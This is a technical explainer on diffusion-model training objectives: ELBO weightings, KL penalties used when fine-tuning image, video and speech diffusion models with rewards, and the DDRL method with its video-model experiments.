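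For a real dataset, the smallest achievable loss is unknown but can be estimated. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss is an average conditional variance, so it depends on the data and the noising process but not on the network's architecture. The best guess at the clean sample, given a noised sample x_t, is an average of all the training samples x_0, weighted in proportion to exp(−‖x_t − α_t x_0‖²/(2σ_t²)). Computing this guess for enough noised samples takes time proportional to the square of the dataset's size, so the paper uses random subsets and corrects for the resulting bias.

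Subtracting the estimated minimum from the loss shows at which noise levels a network still underfits. A training schedule based on this difference improved Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, by 2–14% on CIFAR-10 and 7–25% on 64 × 64 ImageNet. For models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference also followed a power law more closely than the raw loss did. But the estimate treats the training set as the whole data distribution, so a network that reached the minimum could reproduce training images, and Xu and colleagues warn that reaching it may mean overfitting. A small difference therefore shows a close fit to the training set, but not necessarily a small KL divergence from p_data to the model.

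### What the likelihood weighting does

The likelihood weighting has a simple meaning in terms of the log signal-to-noise ratio, λ = log(α_t²/σ_t²), which falls as noise increases. Since g(t)² = −σ_t² dλ/dt, the likelihood-weighted denoising loss is

½ ∫ E‖ε_θ − ε‖² dλ

so every unit of λ counts equally. *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) shows that, in continuous time, the noise schedule affects this loss only through the highest and lowest signal-to-noise ratios. Spending more of the time interval at some noise level does not change the integral. It does change how often training samples that level, and therefore how noisy the estimate of the integral is.

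Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, write the common training losses in one form:

L_w = ½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε_θ − ε‖² dλ

The ELBO has w = 1. Most training uses other weights because developers found that they give better images. *V-GRPO* (2026), which presents a reinforcement-learning method for image models, therefore describes pretraining losses as the ELBO with an added weighting.

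A loss with no explicit weight still has a weighting in this sense. DDPM's simplified loss draws t uniformly and takes the plain squared error in the noise, which implies w(λ) = −dt/dλ. The plain squared error in the velocity implies a different weighting. For the schedule α_t = 1 − t, σ_t = t, *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives (1 − t)/t as the weight on the squared velocity error that recovers the path KL. Omitting this weight multiplies each noise level's contribution by t/(1 − t) = e^{−λ/2}. The table shows the implied w(λ) at three times on this schedule.

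| Time t | λ | ELBO | Plain velocity error | Plain noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.39 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | −4.39 | 1 | 9 | 0.045 |

Compared with the ELBO, the plain velocity loss puts 81 times as much relative weight on t = 0.9 as on t = 0.1, while the noise loss puts the most relative weight on the middle of the range. Only the ratios within a column matter, since multiplying a whole loss by a constant does not change where its minimum is.

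If a network could output the exact conditional mean at every noise level, it would minimise the loss under every positive weighting. A real network makes errors, and the weighting determines which ones training prioritises. The ELBO weights errors at low noise, where only fine detail is missing, much more heavily than the plain velocity loss does.

### What the other weightings optimise

Kingma and Gao prove that if w never decreases as noise increases, the weighted loss is, up to constants, an average of negative ELBOs, each for data with a different amount of noise already added. Minimising the loss therefore trains the model to assign high likelihood to noisy versions of the data, and w determines how much each version counts.

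Three noise levels are enough to show why. Let ℓ_1, ℓ_2 and ℓ_3 be their losses under the ELBO weighting, from least to most noisy. Up to constants, the negative ELBO of nearly clean data is ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + ℓ_3. Data already noised to the second level have ℓ_2 + ℓ_3, and data noised to the third have ℓ_3. Weights of 1, 2 and 5 give

ℓ_1 + 2ℓ_2 + 5ℓ_3 = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + ℓ_3) + (ℓ_2 + ℓ_3) + 3ℓ_3

which is a sum of negative ELBOs with positive coefficients. Weights of 1, 3 and 2 give

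ℓ_1 + 3ℓ_2 + 2ℓ_3 = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + ℓ_3) + 2(ℓ_2 + ℓ_3) − ℓ_3

Subtracting ℓ_3 removes the guarantee, because the difference between two upper bounds need not bound anything. The continuous proof follows the same argument using integration by parts, and the coefficients become the rate at which w increases with t. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) works through this proof in detail and discusses an extension to weightings that are not monotone.

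The plain velocity loss on the 1 − t schedule satisfies the condition, as does velocity prediction with the widely used cosine schedule. The condition fails for noise prediction with the cosine schedule and for EDM, a popular training recipe that gives most weight to intermediate noise levels. Drawing t non-uniformly also changes the weighting, so a velocity loss can fail the condition if training draws t more often from the middle of the interval. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) restates the condition for flow-matching models, which predict velocities, and warns that an arbitrary reweighting may not preserve the bound. The theorem does not apply to a weighting that adapts to each sample, such as one considered in *Rethinking the Design Space*, because such a weighting is not a function of noise level.

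Even a monotone weighting may constrain the model only weakly on clean data. Kingma and Gao note that the coefficient on the ELBO of the data without added noise is typically very small. The plain velocity loss still gives a bound for nearly clean data, but with a large factor. The likelihood weight (1 − t)/t is at most 99 when t is at least 0.01, so the forward KL at t = 0.01 is at most 99 times the loss's excess over its minimum. This factor grows without limit as the cut-off approaches zero.

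### Why training drops the likelihood weighting

One reason is that likelihood weighting gives the loss estimate a high variance. Song and colleagues found that a few noise levels dominated the loss, so its estimate changed greatly from one random draw to the next. They reduced the variance on CIFAR-10 from 98.48 to 0.068 by drawing those noise levels more often and dividing each loss term by how frequently its noise level is drawn, which leaves the expected loss unchanged.

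The other reason is image quality. For one of Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, likelihood weighting with this sampling correction improved the negative log-likelihood from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per dimension but worsened FID from 3.98 to 6.03. On 32 × 32 ImageNet, the negative log-likelihood improved from 3.90 to 3.86 and FID worsened from 8.34 to 11.15. Song and colleagues call the loss of quality slight and see no obvious difference in the images. Still, a rise of a third or more in FID is a considerable drawback for someone who wants good images and has no use for likelihoods.

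Using a monotone weighting hurts sample quality much less. On 64 × 64 ImageNet, Kingma and Gao replaced the usual noise-prediction weighting with a monotone one and improved FID from 1.85 to 1.68. When they made EDM's weighting monotone by holding it constant on the noisy side of its peak, FID stayed at 1.43. A monotone weighting can therefore give the loss a likelihood interpretation without reducing sample quality, though that interpretation mostly concerns noised data.

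The exact weights do not always give more accurate results either. In three forecasting tests in *DiffPTS*, the simplified loss had a lower mean squared error than the exact weights: 0.507 against 0.629, 0.424 against 0.455 and 0.242 against 0.275. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial on estimating the parameters of scientific simulators, recommends likelihood weighting when the goal is to match the likelihood. In its experiments on low-dimensional problems, though, EDM's weighting gave more statistically accurate estimates. A tighter relation between the loss and the KL does not guarantee that a finite network trained for a finite time will reach a smaller KL.

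The weights matter more when the denoising loss trains something besides the denoising network. *Diffusion-Driven State Space Models* (2026) trains an encoder together with a diffusion model of the encoder's outputs. The encoder can lower the loss by making its outputs easier to denoise, so changing the weights changes which outputs it learns to produce. The paper therefore keeps the ELBO weights, under which low noise levels and fine detail influence the encoder most.

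## How is the divergence from a pretrained model bounded step by step?

The usual penalty in reward fine-tuning is the reverse KL to the frozen pretrained model, KL(p_θ || p_ref). Computing it would require the log-densities of finished samples, so developers instead penalise the path KL between the two models. The path KL requires only the densities of the SDE sampler's steps, which are known.

### One squared difference per step

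Suppose both models start from the same Gaussian x_T. The log-ratio of their trajectory densities is then a sum over steps. Averaging it over the trained model's trajectories gives

path KL = Σ_{t=1}^{T} E_{x_t ~ p_θ}[ KL( p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) || p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) ) ]

As with the bound in the previous section, the endpoint KL is at most this sum. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, proved this as a lemma and used the sum as the penalty when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. They keep the variance s_t² of each step fixed and train only the mean μ, so each KL in the sum is a squared difference:

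‖μ_θ(x_t, t) − μ_ref(x_t, t)‖² / (2 s_t²)

If s_t² is the variance from the ELBO derivation, this equals

½ ( SNR(t−1)/SNR(t) − 1 ) ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_ref(x_t, t)‖²

The weight is the same as in the ELBO, but the reference network's prediction replaces the true noise, which removes the large constant in the denoising loss. The path KL is zero when the two networks agree, and it is an upper bound on how far the distribution of finished samples has moved.

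If the two means differ by a tenth of the step's standard deviation, the step contributes 0.005 nats, and 50 such steps contribute 0.25. We could instead estimate the KL from the log-ratio of the two models' densities at each sampled step. That estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 0.1 per step, twenty times the step's KL.

With more and smaller steps the sum becomes an integral, as Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show:

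path KL = ½ ∫_0^T g(t)² E_{x_t ~ p_θ}[ ‖s_θ(x_t, t) − s_ref(x_t, t)‖² ] dt

This formula assumes that the sampler's noise strength equals g(t). An SDE sampler with another strength h(t) can have the same distribution of x_t at every time, but the factor ½ g² becomes (g² + h²)²/(8h²), which is smallest at h = g. At h = 0.1g, the same difference between the networks adds 25.5 times as much to the path KL. At h = 0 the sampler is an ODE and the path KL is infinite, so it is not useful there. Flow models usually sample with an ODE, so Flow-GRPO and similar methods switch to an SDE during training.

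*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) treats the reward minus β times the path KL as a common starting point for recent fine-tuning methods. It covers DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, as well as policy-gradient methods that set β to zero. In the gradient, the KL penalty appears as the difference s_θ − s_ref, which pulls the trained network's prediction towards the reference at each x_t.

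### An average over the trained model's own states

The path KL is an expectation over the noised samples x_t that the model being trained passes through while generating. Estimating it requires running the current model and evaluating the reference network at the same samples. These samples change as training changes the model.

The gradient has two parts because changing θ alters both the KL at each state and which states the sampler reaches later. Fan and colleagues derive both parts but train with only the first, because the second takes more computation. They report that omitting the second part works well in practice, but it changes the optimum.

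Suppose that, under the reference, an early step chooses between two branches with equal probability. The first leads to A (reward 2) or B (reward 0) equally often, and the second always leads to C (reward 1.434). At β = 1, the tilted distribution also gives the branches equal probability. In the first branch, the optimal last step produces A 88% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.762 and a KL of 0.328. A gradient without the second part ignores how the early step affects that later KL. The early step is then trained on expected rewards of 1.762 and 1.434, and ends up choosing the first branch 58% of the time.

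Deng and colleagues avoid policy gradients altogether. Replacing the endpoint KL with the larger path KL turns the objective into a lower bound on the original one. Among all distributions of trajectories, the maximiser of this bound is

p*(x_0, …, x_T) = p_ref(x_0, …, x_T) exp( r(x_0)/β ) / Z

For two trajectories with the same prompt, Z cancels, so the difference between their log-ratios, log p* − log p_ref, must equal the difference in reward divided by β. For example, if the rewards differ by 0.3 and β = 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 3. PRDP trains the model to satisfy this equation by minimising the squared error, and limits how far each update can change the log-ratio to keep the regression stable. The PRDP paper reports stable training on more than 100,000 prompts, where the policy-gradient method DDPO failed. On 45 prompts, the two methods' reward scores were close, at 0.347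 and 0.340 on one reward model.

### The velocity anchor

A method that requires less compute uses only the finished sample, not the trajectory. It adds fresh noise to the sample up to a random time t, runs both networks on the result and penalises ‖v_θ − v_ref‖² with the same weight at every t. This velocity anchor resembles the path KL and fits easily into pretraining code, but it does not bound the reverse KL.

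One reason is the weighting. Suppose the reference generates N(0, s²) and the trained model generates N(m, s²), with both networks exact. On the 1 − t schedule the velocities differ by m t / ((1 − t)² s² + t²) at every x_t. Integrating the square of this gives

- with the path-KL weight for velocities, (1 − t)/t: m²/(2s²), which is exactly the endpoint KL
- with constant weight: π m²/(4s)

A shift of one standard deviation, m = s, always has a KL of 0.5, but the anchor falls from 0.785 at s = 1 to 0.00785 at s = 0.01. Because the anchor can be arbitrarily small while the KL stays at 0.5, no constant multiple of the anchor is an upper bound on the KL. The anchor penalises changes in fine detail too weakly, because the data vary little there.

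Even with correct weights, the anchor can fall below the endpoint KL, depending on where it compares the networks. Suppose generation starts at a single point and goes to M or N with equal probability. The reference always produces A from M, but from N it produces A 10% of the time and B 90%. Fine-tuning changes only the step from N, so that it always produces A. The endpoint KL is then log(1/0.55) = 0.598. The sampler visits N half the time, and the KL there is log 10, so the path KL is 1.151. But if we take the finished samples, which are all A, and noise them back, only 9% reach N, because only 9% of the reference's A samples came through N. The average KL over the re-noised samples is therefore 0.209, about a third of the endpoint KL it is supposed to bound.

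The re-noised average with likelihood weighting would be valid if the trained network's output were the exact score of its own noised samples. We could then apply the theorem from the previous section, treating the model's samples as the data. But reward training does nothing to keep the network's output equal to that score.

Fan and colleagues use an early anchor in their supervised experiments, on re-noised samples from the pretrained model. Their derivation applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, for which it fails in general. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. The step holds on average if the pretrained network's predictions are exact for its own samples. Even then, the result bounds the forward KL from p_ref to p_θ, because the average is over the reference's samples. Their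 training loss also drops one of the bound's weighting factors. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) derive a related term for training on pairs of preferred and rejected images in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. It compares the two networks' noise predictions on re-noised versions of both images, and they note that developers often choose a constant weight.

### Why the optimum can still be right

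Penalising the path KL gives the same optimal final distribution as penalising the endpoint KL, provided the sampler can follow the reference model's trajectories to each sample. The path KL may be much larger than the endpoint KL, but the excess comes only from differences between the two models' trajectories to the same sample. For any distribution of finished samples, we can make the excess zero by reaching each sample along the reference's own trajectories. The smallest path KL for that distribution therefore equals its endpoint KL.

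In the example with M and N, always producing A gave a total KL of 1.151 when only the last step changed. The model can produce the same samples with a lower total if it also changes the first step, going to M 91% of the time, which is how often the reference's trajectories that end at A pass through M. The KL is then 0.389 for the first step and 0.209 for the last, which add up to the endpoint KL of 0.598.

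Gao and colleagues prove the equality for offline reinforcement learning, where the penalty applies to every action the policy generates. By their theorem, the optimal policy under the path KL is also optimal under the KL between distributions of finished actions. They work backwards from the reward to find the best distribution for each denoising step. Together these steps exactly reverse the noising process applied to the tilted distribution. The reference reverses the same noising process applied to the dataset's actions, so the trajectories leading to any given action have the same distribution in both models.

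The proof assumes that the reference network has reached the minimum of its denoising loss and that noising ends at a standard Gaussian. It also allows each step to have any distribution, whereas an actual sampler uses Gaussians of fixed variance. The optimal distribution for a step is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(V/β), where V is the value of the state the step leads to. That product is a Gaussian with the same variance only if V is linear across the width of the step, which is approximately true for small steps. Gao and colleagues report that their samples, generated with 50 steps, closely resembled the tilted distribution on two-dimensional datasets where it is known.

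A Gaussian example illustrates the equality between the endpoint KL and the path KL in continuous time. Let the noising process be dx = −x/2 dt + dw, the reference N(0, 1), the reward r(x_0) = x_0 and β = 1. The tilted distribution is then N(1, 1), and the endpoint KL is 0.5. After noising for time t, the tilted distribution has mean e^{−t/2}, so its score differs from the reference's by e^{−t/2} at every state. The path KL is ½ ∫_0^∞ e^{−t} dt, which is also 0.5.

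### The fixed starting noise

The tilted trajectories can also have a different distribution of x_T from the reference's, and fine-tuning normally keeps that distribution fixed. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, derives the best response to each fixed x_T, which is to tilt the reference's trajectories from that point and normalise them separately. The normaliser is Z(x_T) = E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_T]. Averaging over x_T gives the distribution of finished samples:

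p*(x_0) = p_ref(x_0) exp( r(x_0)/β ) E_ref[ 1/Z(x_T) | x_0 ]

The last factor biases the model towards samples from starting points that tend to lead to low reward, because the model must still use those points as often as the pretrained model did. If x_T and x_0 are independent under the pretrained model, Z(x_T) is constant and the bias disappears.

We can calculate its size in the Gaussian example. If x_T and x_0 have correlation ρ under the reference, the optimum is N(1 − ρ², 1) instead of N(1, 1). For a sampler with constant noise strength h, ρ² = e^{−h²T}.

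| Noising time T | Sampler noise h | Mean of the optimum (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 0 (ODE) | 0 |

Full noising therefore does not keep the bias small if the sampler adds too little noise. The bias is probably small in DPOK, whose noising process leaves almost no signal in x_T and whose sampler adds the full amount of noise. The bias also affects PRDP, because its regression error would be zero only under a trajectory distribution with a tilted x_T, which the model cannot produce.

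One remedy is to train the starting distribution too. Tang first finds the best steps from each x_T, then multiplies the Gaussian density of x_T by Z(x_T) and renormalises. The penalty gains a term for the KL between the new starting distribution and the old one. In the example with T = 1, the new starting distribution is N(0.607, 1), which adds the missing 0.368 to the mean of the finished samples. Tang proves that the finished samples then follow the tilted distribution exactly, without assuming that the pretrained network is exact. But the new starting distribution is generally not Gaussian, so sampling from it may require another model. Tang also notes that the result may not hold for other f-divergence penalties.

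Adjoint Matching, a 2024 fine-tuning method that passes reward gradients backwards along the trajectory, instead chooses the sampler's noise so that x_0 does not depend on x_T. It calls such a noise schedule memoryless. Setting h(t) = g(t) makes the schedule memoryless if noising erases the sample completely, because the reference then generates by reversing the noising process. On the 1 − t schedule, h² = 2t/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5, 18 at t = 0.9 and infinite at t = 1. The sampler therefore adds enough noise at the beginning to remove any trace of its starting point. Only training needs this schedule, because at the optimum the network outputs the exact scores of the noised tilted distribution, so the ODE sampler also generates the tilted distribution.

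### A bound for few-step generators

Some recent models generate an image in one or a few deterministic steps. They have no random steps to compare, and everything depends on the starting noise. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, freeze such a generator and train a second network to change its starting noise. Given Gaussian noise z, this network outputs a correction m(z). The method adds the correction and some fresh noise, then rescales the result to the original length:

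z′ = ‖z‖ (z + m(z) + sε) / ‖z + m(z) + sε‖, with ε ~ N(0, I)

They prove that

KL( distribution of z′ || N(0, I) ) ≤ E‖m(z)‖² / (2s²)

The rescaling keeps z's length fixed, and without a correction the fresh noise turns z with no preferred direction, so z′ is still a standard Gaussian. Adding a correction changes the pair (z, m(z) + sε) only by shifting a Gaussian's mean, which gives the KL on the right. Neither computing z′ from the pair nor running the generator, a fixed function of z′, can increase that KL, so it also bounds the endpoint KL of the finished images. For example, if the corrections have an average squared length of 1 and s = 0.5, the bound is 2 nats.

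The bound can be positive even when the noise distribution has not changed. A correction that rotates every z by the same angle leaves the noise Gaussian, so the true KL is zero, but the penalty is still positive because it depends on the length of the correction.

If we could choose the distribution of z′ freely, its ideal density would be proportional to the Gaussian density times exp(r/β), with r evaluated on the generated image. The generated images would then follow the tilted distribution exactly. Maximising the reward minus the computable bound does not generally achieve this, because z keeps its fixed distribution and z′ depends on z. A fixed x_T causes the same bias. Increasing s weakens the dependence of z′ on z but makes the corrections less precise.

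In a toy problem with two prompts, Kim and colleagues' method reached average rewards of 0.84 and 0.86 with one correction per sample. A separate search for each sample, which used 960 generator runs, reached 0.90 and 0.83.

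## What happens when the denoising loss on data is the penalty?

The step-by-step penalties above need a frozen copy of the pretrained network. Another way to keep a model close to its data is to continue the training that fitted it to the data in the first place. Each update then uses two batches. Samples from the model supply the reward, and samples from the dataset supply the ordinary denoising loss:

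maximise E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[ r(x_0) ] − β L(θ), with L(θ) averaged over x_0 ~ p_data

With likelihood weighting, the denoising loss L is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the forward KL, KL(p_data || p_θ). The objective is therefore a lower bound, up to a constant, on the reward minus β KL(p_data || p_θ). Computing the objective requires neither log-densities nor a reference network.

### From imitation to a KL penalty

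Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used this objective before anyone applied it to images. Their method, Diffusion-QL, trains a small diffusion model to generate an action from the agent's state. The denoising loss on recorded actions trains the model to imitate the dataset (behaviour cloning). The reward term is Q, a learned estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. Training backpropagates the gradient of Q through the whole denoising chain, so the method uses few denoising steps.

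Wang and colleagues choose the denoising loss, rather than deriving it from a KL divergence, because a KL penalty needs explicit densities. The usual way to get those densities was to fit a separate model of the dataset's behaviour, but penalising distance from that model passes on its errors.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued against forward KL for this purpose in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*. If the recorded actions form two clusters, a policy that outputs a single Gaussian can only cover both by also covering the gap between them. The forward KL hardly penalises this, because it weights every region by the density of the data, which is almost zero in the gap. A diffusion policy can represent both clusters without filling the gap, so imitation alone doesn't push it to put probability there. The reward term might, though,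 if Q overestimates the value of actions in the gap.

*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) made the link to KL explicit. Its method, FKPD, learns from pairs of behaviour segments in which one is marked as better. The derivation starts from reward minus a forward KL penalty and replaces the log-likelihood in the penalty with the ELBO, which gives the denoising loss on the dataset. For the reward, FKPD uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make the better segment of each pair more likely relative to the other. The DPO step assumes an optimum proportional to exp(r/ρ), where ρ is a temperature. That is the optimum for reward plus an entropy bonus, with no penalty for moving away from the data. The denoising loss is added afterwards, so minimising the combined loss does not exactly solve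 the original problem.

The added loss clearly helped. On six simulated control tasks, DPO with no penalty made the policy worse every time, while FKPD improved it by 15% to 75%. Shan and colleagues also tested a DPO loss derived from reverse KL, which improved performance on the three manipulation tasks by 7% to 61% but reduced it on the three locomotion tasks by 34% to 89%.

This is weak evidence against reverse KL itself. In that DPO loss, the frozen network only shifts the point at which a pair counts as well separated. The loss can fall while the denoising error of both segments rises, as Shan and colleagues observed. It is also never computed on the policy's own samples, so it cannot penalise those that fall outside the data distribution.

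*DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a text-to-speech model, WaveGrad 2, using listeners' ratings, as predicted by another network, as the reward. It subtracts the denoising loss from the reward, but computes that loss on recordings the model has just generated, which removes the link to the data. A network that outputs the exact scores of its own distribution has the smallest loss possible for that distribution, however far the distribution is from the data. For a model that always produces the same recording, that smallest loss is zero, since subtracting the known recording from x_t reveals the noise. At the start of training, the penalty does favour samples typical of the pretrained model, because the network still denoises those best, but nothing in the formula guarantees that this continues.

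DLPO still raised the predicted rating from 2.90 to 3.65, and the rating from a separate network not used in training rose from 3.74 to 4.02. With DPOK's path KL penalty, the two figures were 3.18 and 3.76. In a test of an earlier version of DLPO, eleven listeners preferred its recordings to the original model's in 67% of comparisons and preferred the original's in 14%. Every method used a penalty weight of 1, but the same weight gives different penalties different strengths, so DLPO's margin over DPOK may come partly from the weighting. Training without any penalty lowered even the reward it was maximising. In this experiment the penalties kept training stable, which is different from preventing reward hacking.

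### A different optimum

Returning to the denoising loss on real data, suppose that training reaches the best possible distribution. Adding a little probability to an outcome x raises the expected reward at the rate r(x) and lowers the forward KL penalty at the rate β p_data(x)/p(x). At the optimum the sum of the two rates is the same number Λ for every outcome the model produces, because otherwise moving probability between outcomes would help. Solving for p gives

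p(x) = β p_data(x) / (Λ − r(x))

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and point out that it belongs to a different family from the tilted distribution. They also note that the optimum can give probability to outcomes outside the reference distribution if those outcomes have the highest reward.

In the three-outcome example, A, B and C have data probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) and rewards 1, 0 and 3, and β = 1. Λ cannot be below 3, since moving more probability to C would then always help. At Λ = 3, the formula gives A a probability of 0.5/2 = 0.25 and B a probability of 0.5/3 = 0.167. The remaining 0.583 goes to C, whereas reverse KL to the data gave (0.731, 0.269, 0). If C's score is a mistake and its true value is −5, as supposed earlier, this optimum has a measured reward of 2 and a true reward of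 −2.67. Raising β to 2.4 removes C altogether, but reverse KL excludes it at any β.

C is cheap because the forward KL charges only for what the data lose. Take a model that produces the data's outcomes in the right proportions 90% of the time and something else 10% of the time. It multiplies the probability of every data outcome by 0.9, so

KL(p_data || p_θ) = −log 0.9 = 0.105 nats

The reverse KL to the data would be infinite. The penalty of 0.105 nats is also the same whatever the other 10% consists of, whether slightly oversharpened photographs or pure static. Producing such samples improves the objective once their reward exceeds the average over the data by 1.05β. In the example, it exceeds that average by 2.5.

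In exchange, the forward KL keeps more probability on lower-reward outcomes that the data do contain. Suppose two outcomes are equally common in the data and one has a reward higher by 10β. The reverse KL optimum gives the lower-reward outcome about 0.005% of the probability, and the forward KL optimum gives it 4.8%. But GX-Chen and colleagues find that how many good outcomes survive depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the direction of the KL. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for language models, that under a KL penalty the best problem-solving strategy takes nearly all the probability once its lead in reward is large enough relative to β.

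### Reshaping the reward

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, set out to combine the forward KL with the tilted optimum. NVIDIA used their method, DDRL, to train its Cosmos-Predict2.5 video models. They acknowledge that simply swapping one KL for the other gives the wrong optimum. Their solution is to transform the reward before maximising it:

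maximise E_{x_0 ~ p_θ}[ λ( (r(x_0) − Z)/β ) ] − KL(p_data || p_θ), with λ(u) = −exp(−u)

Here Z = β log E_{p_data}[ exp(r/β) ], a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to high scores. The penalty in the paper is the KL between whole trajectories, which equals the weighted denoising loss up to a constant. λ always increases with the reward, so it ranks samples in the same order as the reward does.

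Putting the transformed reward into the formula for the forward KL optimum gives

p(x) = p_data(x) / ( Λ + exp( −(r(x) − Z)/β ) )

When Λ = 0, this becomes the tilted distribution p_data(x) exp((r(x) − Z)/β), whose probabilities already add up to one by the definition of Z.

In the example, exp(Z) is the average of e and 1, or 1.859, so Z = 0.620. The transformed rewards of A, B and C are −0.684, −1.859 and −0.093. A gets probability 0.5/0.684 = 0.731 and B gets 0.5/1.859 = 0.269. C's transformed reward is still the highest, but it lies below Λ = 0, so giving C any probability would lower the objective. The same is true of any outcome outside the data, because the transformed reward λ is always negative. The optimum is (0.731, 0.269, 0), as it should be.

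This is a stronger guarantee than the path KL gives. When p_ref mistakenly gave C a probability of 0.001, C's probability could still reach 60% under the reverse KL to p_ref at β = 0.3. DDRL's objective keeps the model close to the data instead of to p_ref, so this kind of pretraining error doesn't affect its optimum.

The repair depends on an accurate Z. If we use Z = 1 instead of 0.620, the transformed rewards become −1, −2.718 and −0.135, and the optimum gives C a probability of 23%. In this example, any Z above about 0.74 gives C a positive probability. An underestimate is safer. At Z = 0, the optimum is (0.645, 0.355, 0), which still excludes C but favours A less than the correct Z does.

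### What the algorithm leaves out

The published algorithm does not use the transform. For each prompt it generates a group of samples, standardises their rewards and divides by β:

A = (r − group mean) / (β × group standard deviation)

DDRL then raises the log-probability of each sampling step in proportion to A while lowering the plain noise-prediction error on data. Ye and colleagues say they drop the transform λ to keep reward scales comparable with the baselines, and NVIDIA's summary of the method repeats this. They also omit the likelihood weights from the denoising loss, for stability. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes DDRL as a reinforcement-learning loss plus a weighted forward KL, without the transform.

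Without λ, subtracting the group mean cannot replace Z. It reduces gradient noise, but subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the optimum of a linear objective. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the optimum, because β times the standard deviation replaces β. In the three-outcome example with β = 1 and very large groups, training would settle where the standard deviation is 1.25.

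| Objective, β = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL to the data | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Forward KL, plain reward | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| Forward KL, transformed reward | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Forward KL, standardised reward | 0.313 | 0.208 | 0.479 |

Standardising also makes the penalty weaker for prompts whose samples all score about the same, because a difference of 0.01 between two samples' scores can then count as much as a difference of 1 for another prompt.

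The theorem that DDRL reaches the tilted distribution therefore does not cover the algorithm Ye and colleagues ran. There may also be a numerical reason for leaving λ out. Their video experiments use β = 0.01, so a sample whose reward is 0.1 below Z would have a transformed reward of −exp(10), about −22,000, and a few poor samples would dominate every update.

### The case against the path KL

The usual penalty, the path KL, compares the two networks at states the model generates. Ye and colleagues developed DDRL because they think that, as the reward pulls the model away from the data, these states become unlike anything the reference network saw in training, so the reference network's predictions there are a poor guide to what the data look like.

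The evidence is a run of Flow-GRPO, which penalises the path KL, with a large coefficient (β = 0.1). The KL levelled off around the middle of training, but later checkpoints still produced videos with noise textures, so monitoring only the KL can miss this failure. The run does not show that the path KL stopped being a bound on the distance from p_ref. A KL of 10 nats, for example, allows a model to produce only videos of a kind that the reference produces once in 22,000 samples. The noise textures could have appeared because p_ref is a poor substitute for p_data far from the data or, more simply, because the KL levelled off at too high a value.

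The selective penalty of He and colleagues also compares networks on the model's own samples, but they update the reference during training so that it stays relevant. They report that this penalty prevented reward hacking. If it works, comparing networks on the model's own samples cannot be the whole problem.

### Videos and votes

For the main experiments, Ye and colleagues started from two versions of NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video model, with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. One reward, VideoAlign, averages scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. The other, VBench, averages five automatic measures such as smoothness and background consistency. DDRL took its data from the high-quality set that the developers had used for supervised fine-tuning. The baselines were Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty and instead starts all samples for a prompt from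 the same noise. The whole project took about a million GPU hours.

Because a higher reward may be a sign of reward hacking, fifteen people also compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced which. They made about 9,600 comparisons. The table gives each method's VideoAlign reward and, in brackets, its win rate against DDRL minus its loss rate, both as percentages.

| Model and task | No reward training | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | DDRL |
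|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, text to video | 0.408 (−22.9) | 0.715 (−10.5) | 0.408 (−6.7) | 0.604 |
| 2B, image to video | 0.079 (−4.2) | 0.254 (−6.4) | 0.069 (−13.0) | 0.177 |
| 14B, text to video | 0.359 (−8.4) | 0.494 (−4.9) | 0.476 (−6.7) | 0.555 |
| 14B, image to video | 0.058 (−12.5) | 0.160 (−5.9) | 0.128 (−11.6) | 0.134 |

With VBench as the reward, the vote differences ranged from −3.1 to −15.7, so DDRL won all 24 comparisons across three opponents, two model sizes, two tasks and two rewards. DanceGRPO often had a higher reward than DDRL but still lost the vote. When the 2B model generated video from text, DanceGRPO raised the scores for visual and motion quality but lowered the score for agreement with the prompt from 1.69 to 1.50, while DDRL raised all three.

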